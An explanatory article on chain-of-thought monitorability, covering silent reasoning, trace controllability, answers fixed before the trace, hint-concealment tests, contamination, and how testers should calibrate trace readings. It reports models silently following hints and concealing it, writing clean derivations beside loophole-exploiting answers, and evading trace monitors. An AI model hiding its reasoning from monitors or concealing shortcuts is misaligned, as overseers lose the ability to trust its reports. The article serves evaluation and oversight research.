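Understanding AI, a newsletter, cites an independent test in which Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without a trace were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this doesn't mean Astra solves 8.6 times as many tasks. If Fable 5.1 solves 50% of a set of tasks, its odds are 1, Astra's are 8.6, and Astra solves about 90%. If Fable 5.1 solves 10%, Astra solves about 49%. The newsletter doesn't describe the test, so the figure is less useful than the time-horizon estimates, which come with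 a description of the tasks.

AISI cautions that contamination, meaning that test problems or their answers were in the training data, may have inflated its 30-minute estimate. It also had limited testing time. Contamination is a particular problem for this measurement because a model can answer without writing a trace whether it remembers the answer or works it out in its layers. Developers and testers therefore have no trace to help them distinguish the two, but they can still compare the model's results on new and old problems.

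### Reusing layers before each token

Part of Astra's no-trace ability may come from recurrent depth. A conventional language model passes information through its layers once, from first to last, to produce each token. A model with recurrent depth sends information from a later layer back to an earlier one, so it uses some layers more than once per token. Understanding AI gives the example of a 100-layer model that, looped twice, might reason nearly as well as a 200-layer model. The smaller model would need less memory and cost less to run.

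The chain identification task from Ran-Milo and colleagues shows how looping through a model's layers could shorten its trace. The model has to find the end of the chain 3→7→2→5, starting from 3. If it can follow one arrow per pass, it has to write 7 and 2 before it can write 5. If looping lets it follow two arrows per pass, it can write 2 and then 5. If it can follow three, it can write 5 immediately, with no reasoning trace before the answer.

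For a chain of 60 arrows, a model that follows one arrow per pass writes 59 intermediate points, and a model that follows two arrows per pass writes 29. Doubling the number of arrows per pass roughly halves the trace on a long problem and removes it on a short enough one. Real models don't follow a fixed number of steps per pass, but Understanding AI describes a similar pattern in Astra, which can often answer fairly easy problems directly and still writes traces for harder ones, though shorter traces than earlier models would write.

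After *The Information* reported on the technique in September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the depth of computation in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". By depth he means the number of computations that have to happen one after another before the model produces a token. If he is right, Astra can't do anything close to unlimited private reasoning between tokens. Several people who had been alarmed by the news, including the forecaster Thomas Larsen, were relieved.

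The reply leaves some room for a large change in depth from one model to the next, because it compares each model with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. A model with half of GPT-4's depth and one with twice its depth would both be within a factor of two of GPT-4, but they would differ from each other by a factor of four. Depth also doesn't measure how well a model uses its layers. A model can learn to do more in the same number of steps, as a practised person can do longer sums in their head.

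Critics are more worried about later models. If a little looping makes a model better and cheaper, developers have a reason to add more, and each addition would move more steps out of the trace. Pachocki says he wants to prevent a race in that direction.

### Following instructions about the trace

Controllability is how well a model can follow instructions about what its trace should look like. It affects how much the trace is just a by-product of solving the problem, but it doesn't measure how much of the reasoning the model writes down.

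OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, published in March 2026, introduces more than 13,000 tasks. Each pairs a problem from an existing benchmark, such as GPQA, with one instruction about the trace. The model might have to use only lowercase letters, avoid certain words, or add a given word to each sentence. The score is the share of traces that follow the instruction.

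On the divisibility item, the instruction could be to avoid the word "multiple". The model would have to write something like "142 numbers that 7 goes into", and using "multiple" even once would count as a failure.

The 13 models in the study scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. They often recognised in the trace that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Larger models scored somewhat higher, but the gain tapered off with size, and scores fell when models reasoned for longer. The score of a version of Olmo-3-7B trained with RL on maths fell more than tenfold during training.

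The researchers don't know why controllability was so low, but trace length may account for part of it. If each sentence has a 99% chance of complying with an instruction, a 10-sentence trace will comply throughout 90% of the time, a 100-sentence trace 37% and a 300-sentence trace 5%. So outcome RL can lower controllability just by making traces longer. It also doesn't reward the model for following instructions about its trace.

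In the Astra system card, OpenAI compared traces of similar length, between 750 and 1,250 tokens. Financial Express reports that GPT-5.5 Thinking complied in 1.7% of them, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. Because the lengths are similar, shorter traces can't explain the increase.

The comparison still isn't between equal tasks, because a problem on which Astra writes 1,000 tokens is probably harder than one on which GPT-5.5 writes that many. Harder problems might leave a model less freedom over its wording, in which case the comparison understates Astra's advantage. These figures also aren't exactly comparable with the March scores, which cover traces of all lengths.

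High controllability weakens inferences from what a trace leaves out. If a model can easily keep the word "roughly" out of its traces, the absence of that word is weaker evidence that the model didn't estimate. High controllability is not evidence that a model is hiding anything, though. The tasks ask for visible changes of style, and OpenAI describes them as practical proxies for something much harder to test.

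### Separating the causes

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki and fourteen colleagues at OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study of what drives these changes. They measured how pretraining, architecture, RL and text written by other models each affect no-trace ability and controllability, which they use as stand-ins for monitorability.

They found that no-trace reasoning improves with some architectural changes and with lower perplexity in the base model. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities p₁, …, p_N to the N tokens that actually occur in a text, then:

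perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

For three tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction, which comes from larger or better pretraining. One plausible reason perplexity is linked to no-trace ability is that much human text gives results without the working. To predict the number after "the count is" in such a text, a model has to calculate it within its layers or remember it.

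A model's ability to solve problems without writing out its reasoning therefore depends at least partly on what happens before RL begins. When a newer model writes shorter traces on a benchmark than an older one, the RL reward isn't necessarily the cause.

The role of architecture is harder to assess. When Astra came out, Tomek Korbak, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the company believed the drop in monitorability came from a jump in intelligence, not from architectural changes or direct pressure on the trace. The November finding doesn't contradict this outright, since an architectural change could improve no-trace reasoning and still account for little of the drop in Astra. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* doubts this explanation. It extrapolates a no-trace horizon of 5 to 9 minutes from Astra's general capabilities, compared with AISI's estimate of 30, and concludes that something other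 than capability must have changed. However, the extrapolation is informal, and contamination may have inflated AISI's estimate.

Pachocki and colleagues found that RL and model-generated data can increase controllability, which looks like the opposite of the Olmo result. Korbak also reported that controllability rose during Astra's RL, which hadn't happened with earlier models.

The two results may differ because "RL" covers different kinds of training. The Olmo model was trained on maths, while frontier models are also trained on tasks that involve talking to people, working with other AI systems and using tools. Pachocki has written that developers have to supervise many of these interactions, which blurs the boundary between a model's reasoning and its communication. A model that learns to phrase its messages carefully may do the same in its trace, as in the spillover that Redwood Research's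 reviewer described. So there is evidence that some RL raises controllability, but not that rewarding only right answers does. The one clear measurement during training on maths alone shows a large fall.

Training on model-generated data could raise controllability. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* notes that Claude models used to have far more control over their traces than OpenAI's models did, possibly because Anthropic accidentally exposed some traces to the reward. A new model trained on text from a model with such a history might pick up some of that control, even if its own traces were never exposed to the reward. This mechanism is a guess, and nobody outside OpenAI can check whether it applies to Astra.

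The causes also overlap. Korbak found that controllability and no-trace ability were strongly correlated across a few generations of OpenAI's models. This may be because a model that stores every intermediate result in its trace can't easily change the wording without risking the answer, so a model that depends less on its trace has more freedom in how it writes it. If so, better pretraining could raise controllability by improving no-trace ability, even if RL were unchanged. The correlation could also come from something else that grew with each generation, such as the amount of RL.

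Pachocki and colleagues expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their traces, but they call both of their measures imperfect. Inc. Russia mentions, as one reason for caution, that in separate tests models with more control over their traces were no better at avoiding monitors.

Published results can't show how much each of these causes contributed to the drop from Sol to Astra, because OpenAI changed several of them between the two models. OpenAI says it is investigating whether it can reverse the rise in controllability in future training runs. If it did so by changing only the RL, keeping the same base model and architecture, that would be much stronger evidence about the role of RL than any comparison between released models.

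## What a trace from a newer model can show about a benchmark answer

Whatever made the newest models harder to monitor, a tester outside the developer still has a correct answer, a trace and a practical question: did the model use the intended method? Anyone who reads the method straight off the trace relies on four premises:

1. The model wrote the trace before it settled on the answer.
2. The answer depended on the trace.
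3. A reader can understand the trace.
4. The trace contains the decisive steps.

If all four premises are true, the trace shows how the model solved the item. On the divisibility item, a trace with a count of 142 multiples of 7, a subtraction of 12 and a final answer of 130 would show that the model counted. If any premise is false, a model that remembered 130 could have written the same trace.

### Answers that come before the trace

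A reasoning model writes its trace before its answer, but the answer may already be fixed before the trace begins. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for such cases in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They stopped each trace at many points and tried to predict the final answer in three ways. They used a probe, a small classifier, to predict it from activity inside the network. They made the model answer immediately, without finishing the trace. They also had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and judge whether it pointed to an answer.

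On MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly test knowledge, the probe and the forced answer were accurate almost from the start, long before the reader could tell which option the model would choose. On GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA, all three methods started much lower and improved gradually. The team measured the gap between how fast the probe and the reader improved over the trace. A gap near 0 means the text and the internal answer develop together. For R1 the gap was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS it was 0.435 and 0.227, so its text lagged behind its internal answer even on hard questions.

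One MMLU-Redux question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe predicted R1's answer with over 90% confidence before the trace began. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through the four options three times, while the probe's confidence didn't change. A reader would see R1 carefully eliminating options to reach an answer that the probe could already predict.

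Not every easy question went this way. On one about Python, R1 first favoured the answer that fits Python 2. At step 38 it considered how Python 3 differs and switched its answer, and the probe's prediction changed with it. Across the MMLU-Redux traces, R1 wrote remarks such as "wait" or reconsidered a step about half as often when the probe was confident throughout (0.020 times per step, against 0.045). Such a remark is therefore a fairly good sign that the answer was unsettled at some point in the trace, though Boppana and colleagues found no consistent timing relationship between the remarks and the shifts inside the network.

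Their data also suggest that, even on the hard questions in GPQA-Diamond, a good part of a typical trace may add little to the answer. When they stopped R1 as soon as the probe's confidence reached 80%, it kept 97% of its accuracy and used half as many tokens.

### Hints too complex to use silently

Outcome RL can most directly weaken the second premise, that the answer depended on the trace. Li and colleagues trained a 7B image-rating model that kept giving good ratings after they replaced its trace with a wrong one. The usual reply is that a model must reason in the text when a problem is hard enough.

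In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons and colleagues gave Google's Gemini models two kinds of hint on GPQA questions. A simple hint named a wrong option, and a complex hint required a calculation to identify the option. The models often followed simple hints without mentioning them. They followed complex hints barely more often than chance would predict, and when they did, they worked through the calculation in the trace.

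METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, also studied hints too complex for a model to use without writing out its reasoning. The 2025 report by Deng and colleagues, *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, concludes what its title states. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, cites both studies in a January 2026 issue brief, also called *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. The Forum holds that reading traces works best against harms that need complex reasoning and fails against those that don't.

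Dhoot, in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (2026), repeated the experiment with 11 models from six developers. Each model got 60 GPQA questions that it could answer unaided at least half the time. The share of answers that silently followed a simple hint exceeded the baseline by 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and by 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, no model exceeded the baseline by more than 5 points.

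Dhoot then measured how much each model needed its trace, with a score called decode-necessity:

decode-necessity = accuracy at working out the hint with a trace − accuracy when forced to answer immediately

One hint told the model to compute (381 × 350) mod 4, the remainder after dividing the product by 4, and to count the options from A = 0. The product is 133,350 and the remainder is 2, so the hint points to C. Most of the models needed a trace for multiplications like this, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. Nearly every model could solve simple logic puzzles without a trace, but GPT-OSS-120B and Olmo-3-32B could not.

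Whether a hint is too complex to use silently therefore depends on the model. Even models that could work out a hint silently mostly did so in their traces, and no pairing of model and hint had a concealment rate above 30%. Dhoot points out that this openness is a tendency that training against monitors could remove. The experiment also doesn't show whether a model that ignored a complex hint was unable to use it or not inclined to.

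A model's answer to a benchmark question can depend heavily on its trace even when the model is recalling the answer rather than deriving it. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) examined questions that require almost no derivation, including a set in which 903 of 1,000 need only a single fact. Reasoning still improved the answers, mainly by helping the models recall what they already knew.

### Unreadable and missing steps

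Language mixing and private vocabulary cast doubt on the third premise, that a reader can understand the trace. This objection is probably the easiest to answer, because a reader can translate Chinese, fill in shorthand and test a second server, and most models whose raw traces outsiders have read write fairly ordinary prose. Drift in word meanings, like o3's, is harder to handle because a reader may not notice that "scoreboard" means the answer key. If the developer supplies only a summary, a reader can't recover what it leaves out.

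The fourth premise, that the trace includes the decisive steps, is the weakest. In hint tests, models often leave out the sentence that explains their answer. Zaman and Srivastava argue that such a trace may be incomplete without being unfaithful. That is a good defence of the trace as an honest partial account, but it doesn't help a tester much, because the missing part may be the part that matters. On the divisibility item, the tester needs to know where the 12 came from. A trace could record every other step correctly and still not show whether the model divided 999 by 77 or remembered the answer and worked backwards.

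### Traces that revealed recall

Testers have nonetheless caught recall by reading traces. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the evidence began with a trace. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real bug reports in public software projects, and hidden tests decide whether a model's fix is right. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called edit_only, which the task description didn't ask for. In its trace, GPT-5.2 wrote that the parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". Django did introduce it in version 4.1, and the model evidently knew this from the release notes.

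OpenAI then ran a separate memory test, because one sentence in one trace can't show how widespread recall is. GPT-5 prompted three models, GPT-5.2 Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, over 15 turns per task to try to make them reproduce the original fix. GPT-5 could see the fix, so another model checked that its prompts didn't reveal too much. Each of the three models reproduced a fix or details of a task description word for word on some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number.

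The hidden tests make this recall especially useful. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that o3 often failed and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, including tests that required details missing from the description. A model that reasons well from the description will fail such a test unless it remembers the fix.

The ARC-AGI puzzles are coloured grids, but ARC Prize, the foundation behind them, sends them to models as plain numbers and doesn't mention colours or ARC. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think nevertheless wrote "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid", which matches ARC's own colour code. ARC Prize (2025) concludes that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material.

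The official scores come from private puzzles, so the model can't simply have remembered the answers. Its familiarity with the format is closer to the milder leak that Nwadike and colleagues describe, in which a model has practised on many similar problems. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, calls this a new form of contamination. ARC Prize says it doesn't know how much the familiarity helps. The colour names show that the model recognised the format, but a reader has to examine the rest of the trace to see how it solved the puzzle.

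In both cases the model happened to write down something it could only have learned in advance. If GPT-5.2 had added the parameter without comment, its trace would have looked like good programming.

### Scoring the model without its trace

In *The Illusion of Reasoning*, Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) test for recall by making a model answer immediately, without a reasoning trace. They use the original items and copies with a new story and new numbers. A model that can do the arithmetic without writing it out should do about equally well on both, whereas a model that remembers answers should do worse on the copies.

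They tested two 7-billion-parameter maths models whose developers had confirmed training on parts of GSM8K and MATH. As a control, they used GSM1K, a similar set published after the models' training data ended. The table shows how often the models answered correctly without a trace.

| Model and problems | Original | Reworded, same numbers | Reworded, new numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math, MATH | 37.3% | 30.0% | 20.4% |
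| Qwen2.5-Math, MATH | 49.3% | 43.1% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM1K | 16.0% | not tested | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, GSM1K | 23.3% | not tested | 22.2% |

When the numbers changed, both models lost 17 or 18 points on MATH but almost nothing on the control set. When the models could write a trace, their scores on the original and altered problems were statistically indistinguishable, so the ordinary benchmark score did not reveal the leak.

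The middle column matters for testers who reword items to prevent recall. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses both kinds of edit to separate recall from silent reasoning, on the idea that a model relying on memory may fail when the wording changes. In Lan and colleagues' results, more than half of the advantage on MATH remained after rewording, so changing the numbers is the stricter test.

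Lan and colleagues turn each gap into a "contamination confidence" between 0.5 and 1. They first calculate p, the probability of a gap at least this large if there were no leak, and then

B = 1 / (−e × p × ln p), confidence = B / (B + 1)

for p below about 0.37, with a confidence of 0.5 otherwise. A p of 0.05 gives about 0.71 and a p of 0.01 gives about 0.89. B is an upper limit on how strongly the data can favour a leak, so these are generous figures. The confidence also rises with the number of items, which means that a trivial gap on a very large benchmark could score close to 1. The gap in percentage points is more useful to a reader.

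The method controls for silent calculation, which makes it suitable for GPT-6 Astra, a model that solves many problems without writing a trace. But if Astra got 98% of both versions right, the test couldn't detect recall, because there would be too little room for a gap between the scores. The method is also harder to enforce on closed models, because Lan and colleagues can start an open model's response for it but can only ask a closed model to skip its reasoning.

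### From a score to the strength of evidence

Suppose a tester knows nothing about how a model solved the divisibility item and gives even odds to the intended method and a shortcut. A reader then studies the trace and finds no sign of a shortcut. How far the odds should move depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the reader clears a trace from the intended method than one from a shortcut:

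likelihood ratio = share of honest traces the reader clears ÷ share of shortcut traces the reader misses

A g-mean² score is the reader's catch rate multiplied by the rate of correct clearances. If the two rates are equal, the score gives this ratio directly, and the reader's accuracy is the square root of the score.

| g-mean² | Accuracy both ways | Likelihood ratio | Chance of the intended method after a clean reading |
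|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 80% | 4 | 80% |
| 0.42 | 65% | 1.8 | 65% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 1 | 50% |

The first two scores are close to the highest peak that Xiong and colleagues got from Qwen3-4B and one of the lower peaks of their 1.5-billion-parameter model, respectively. The best of these traces would move a tester from 50% to 80%, and the weaker ones to 65%, which is a small gain for reading a long derivation.

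The tester's starting estimate matters as much as the reading of the trace. If the tester already had good reason to think there was a 90% chance that the model used the intended method, a clean reading with a likelihood ratio of 4 would raise that to 97%, and an equally strong suspicious reading would lower it only to 69%. For an old public item where the tester starts at 20%, the same clean reading would raise the estimate only to 50%.

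Several assumptions make the table look more exact than it is. One is that readers are equally good at catching shortcuts and clearing honest traces, which is rarely true. A reader who catches every shortcut and clears 64% of honest traces also scores 0.64, and their clean reading would be conclusive. A reader who catches 64% of shortcuts and clears every honest trace has the same score, but their clean reading has a ratio of only 1/0.36, or 2.8.

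The two clues in the previous cases can differ greatly in strength. Suppose a reader looks only for outright admissions of recall and finds them in 10% of recalled answers and 0.1% of others. The g-mean² is about 0.10, worse than the 0.25 expected from a coin flip. But an admission multiplies the odds of recall by 100, while the lack of one multiplies the odds of the intended method by only 1.1.

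Xiong and colleagues' published scores also differ from the simple product. They score each question, correct for answers that chance would have produced, and then average the results. Two questions with scores of 1.00 and 0.28 average 0.64. The square root of that average suggests an accuracy of 80%, but the square roots of the two scores average only 76%.

The biggest assumption is that catching a planted hint resembles catching a shortcut. The models tested were small, and the main scores came from a single model that read the traces and had been told which hint to look for. Every hint also pointed to a wrong answer, so a model that followed one had to contradict its own working. A model that remembers the right answer has no such conflict to mention. The 80% figure is therefore probably optimistic as an estimate of what a trace shows about method.

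Reading more traces from the same model helps less than one would expect. Three clean traces would combine to a ratio of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 if the reader's errors were independent. But a model that habitually leaves out remembered answers will leave them out of all three, so the ratio stays near 4.

A benchmark report usually needs the share of items that a model solved as intended, not a verdict on each one. That calculation uses the same two rates:

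share solved as intended = (share cleared + catch rate − 1) ÷ (clear rate + catch rate − 1)

If a reader is right about 80% of the traces that should be cleared and 80% of those that shouldn't, and clears 70 of 100 traces, the estimated share that should be cleared is (0.7 + 0.8 − 1)/(0.8 + 0.8 − 1), or 83%. If both rates are 65%, the estimate is 117%, which is impossible and shows that the reader's rates on the hint test don't apply to these items.

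### A derivation, a multiple-choice question and a long task

Traces are most informative on long derivations, where each step needs the result of the one before. On these problems, the text and the model's internal answer tend to develop together, and a model that uses a complicated hint usually works through it in the trace. Guesses also tend to be visible because they leave a gap in the proof. The mathematicians in Epoch AI's study noticed such a gap when o3-mini applied a conjecture it hadn't proved.

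Whether a derivation counts as long depends on the model. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that Astra's no-trace horizon on mathematics is about 30 minutes, so Astra may solve, without writing anything, around half of the problems that take a skilled person that long. A tester can assume that Astra did most of the work in the text only if the problem would take a skilled person much longer than 30 minutes. A short school-competition problem that models had to work out in writing in 2024 may no longer require it.

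Multiple-choice questions are at the other extreme. In 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux traces from R1, the probe's confidence in the final answer started at 90% or higher and never fell below that. A blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, and a model can also pick an option because the others look wrong, which a tidy trace may not mention. If the divisibility item offered 52, 130, 142 and 900, a rough estimate would be enough to choose. The trace is useful mainly when it shows the model really changing its answer, as in the Python question. A tester learns more about the model's method by removing the options, changing the limit to 700 and asking for an immediate answer.

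In a long agentic task, a model takes many steps with tools or in a simulated world and writes some reasoning between its actions. For example, it might build and test a program that solves the divisibility item for any limit. Besides the trace, the tester also has a log of the files opened, commands run and moves made. A plan in the trace that doesn't match the log is suspect, and a fix written before the model has opened the relevant file suggests recall.

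ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* used traces and scores together. ARC-AGI-3 puts models into unfamiliar games without instructions. In one game, Opus 4.7 worked out by step 23 that it had to rotate a piece and then place it. But it pursued the wrong goal, making whole shapes overlap, and by step 60 it was counting progress it hadn't made. It scored 0%, the same as a model that had understood nothing.

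ARC Prize also found that both models repeatedly explained new games as versions of existing ones, such as Tetris, Sokoban and Pong, and chose their moves accordingly. In these runs the analogies misled them. If one had fit, the model could have won without the exploration that the benchmark is meant to measure, and the trace would have been the only clue to this.

False alarms are likely in long tasks. If a reader wrongly flags just 1% of steps, a 200-step run has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm. The reader therefore needs to check each flag against the log, or flag only passages that affected the result. A reader can just as easily miss recall, because the evidence may be a single remark like the one about edit_only.

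### What a benchmark report should state

The Frontier Model Forum's brief asks developers to run standard tests of monitorability and publish the results in model cards. It deliberately doesn't ask them to publish internal traces, because public attention might push developers to clean up the text. A benchmark report can tell readers how reliable the traces are without publishing them. The table lists six things to report, with invented entries for a model that scored 90 on a benchmark of 100 short mathematics problems.

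| What to state | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Raw trace or summary | Raw traces, which the developer shared with the testers only |
| Known training on traces | No deliberate reward; a grader saw about 1% of traces by accident |
| Score without a trace | 40 on the original items, 25 with new numbers |
| Readability | Average legibility grade 97%; two traces needed translation |
| Reader agreement | Two readers agreed on 78 of the 90 correct answers |
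| Hint test on the same model | Reader caught 80% of hint uses and cleared 80% of other traces |

The first two entries show readers what kind of text they are reading. An entry of "unknown" is also informative when it is true, since outsiders rarely know which older models' traces a new model learned to imitate. A report on an open model should also name the provider that ran it, because the reported legibility of R1 seems to depend heavily on the provider.

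The score without a trace gives a better starting point than even odds. In the example, 15 more answers were right on the original items than on the altered ones. If those 15 were recalled, they make up a sixth of the 90 correct answers, so the odds of a method other than recall are 5 to 1. With a likelihood ratio of 4, a clean reading of the trace raises the odds to 20 to 1, or 95%, and a suspicious one lowers them to 5 to 4, or 56%. These figures are rough, because a model may remember an answer and still work the problem out when it has room to write, and because the comparison doesn't detect educated guesses, which also work on altered items.

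Readability needs separate grades for legibility and coverage, because a model can write clear prose that leaves out the reasoning behind its answer. Anwar and colleagues' models wrote sound derivations beside answers that exploited a loophole, and they got nearly full marks for legibility.

Raw agreement between readers overstates their reliability because some of it happens by chance. If two readers each clear 80% of traces at random, they agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the readers agree on 78 of 90 traces, or 86.7%, kappa is (0.867 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.58, which is moderate. A report with only one reader leaves out a source of error, since Xiong and colleagues' scores on code questions depended considerably on the reader model.

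A report of the hint test should give the catch rate and the clear rate separately, since the likelihood ratio needs both. It should also include how often the model followed the hints. Dhoot found that following hints and concealing it are different tendencies. Gemini 3 Flash followed simple hints most often but was average at concealing it, while GPT-5.5 followed them moderately often and concealed it the most. If a model rarely follows hints, the test leaves few cases to measure, and the report should give the number of cases.

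### Why each generation needs its own calibration

A hint test shows how far a reader can trust one model's traces. The result may not hold for the next model in the series, because a new generation changes both what the reader sees and which benchmark items need a trace.

Boppana and colleagues saw the second change in the R1 family. On the same MMLU-Redux questions, the probe could barely predict the 1.5-billion-parameter model's final answer at the start of its trace, and became accurate only in the second half. For the full R1, with 671 billion parameters, it was accurate almost immediately. A reader who judged by the small model would conclude that models have to reason in writing to answer these questions, but the large one doesn't. Dhoot's multiplications have the same problem across developers, because GPT-5.5 can silently decode a hint that most models have to decode in the text.

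Suppose a reader catches 80% of shortcuts and clears 80% of honest traces on an older model. A newer model mentions its shortcuts less often, so the reader now catches only 50% of them but still clears 80% of honest traces. The likelihood ratio of a clean trace falls from 4 (0.8/0.2) to 1.6 (0.8/0.5). If the intended method and a shortcut were equally likely beforehand, a clean trace now implies a 62% chance that the model used the intended method, but a tester relying on the old calibration would report 80%. If the reader clears 70 of 100 traces, the estimated share solved as intended is 67%, but the old rates would give 83%. The tester couldn't detect this error from the traces alone, because a model that mentions fewer of its shortcuts produces more clean readings.

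The drop in monitorability from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra suggests that such changes happen between neighbouring releases. The drop was concentrated in certain tests, so a tester can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

A benchmark problem that was private when one model was trained may be on the web, with its solution, by the time the next one is trained, so testers have to repeat the comparison between original and altered numbers. This takes less work than building a new benchmark. A hint test on 200 questions that follows the set-up of Xiong and colleagues takes four responses per question for each of three hints and at least four without a hint, or at least 3,200 in all.
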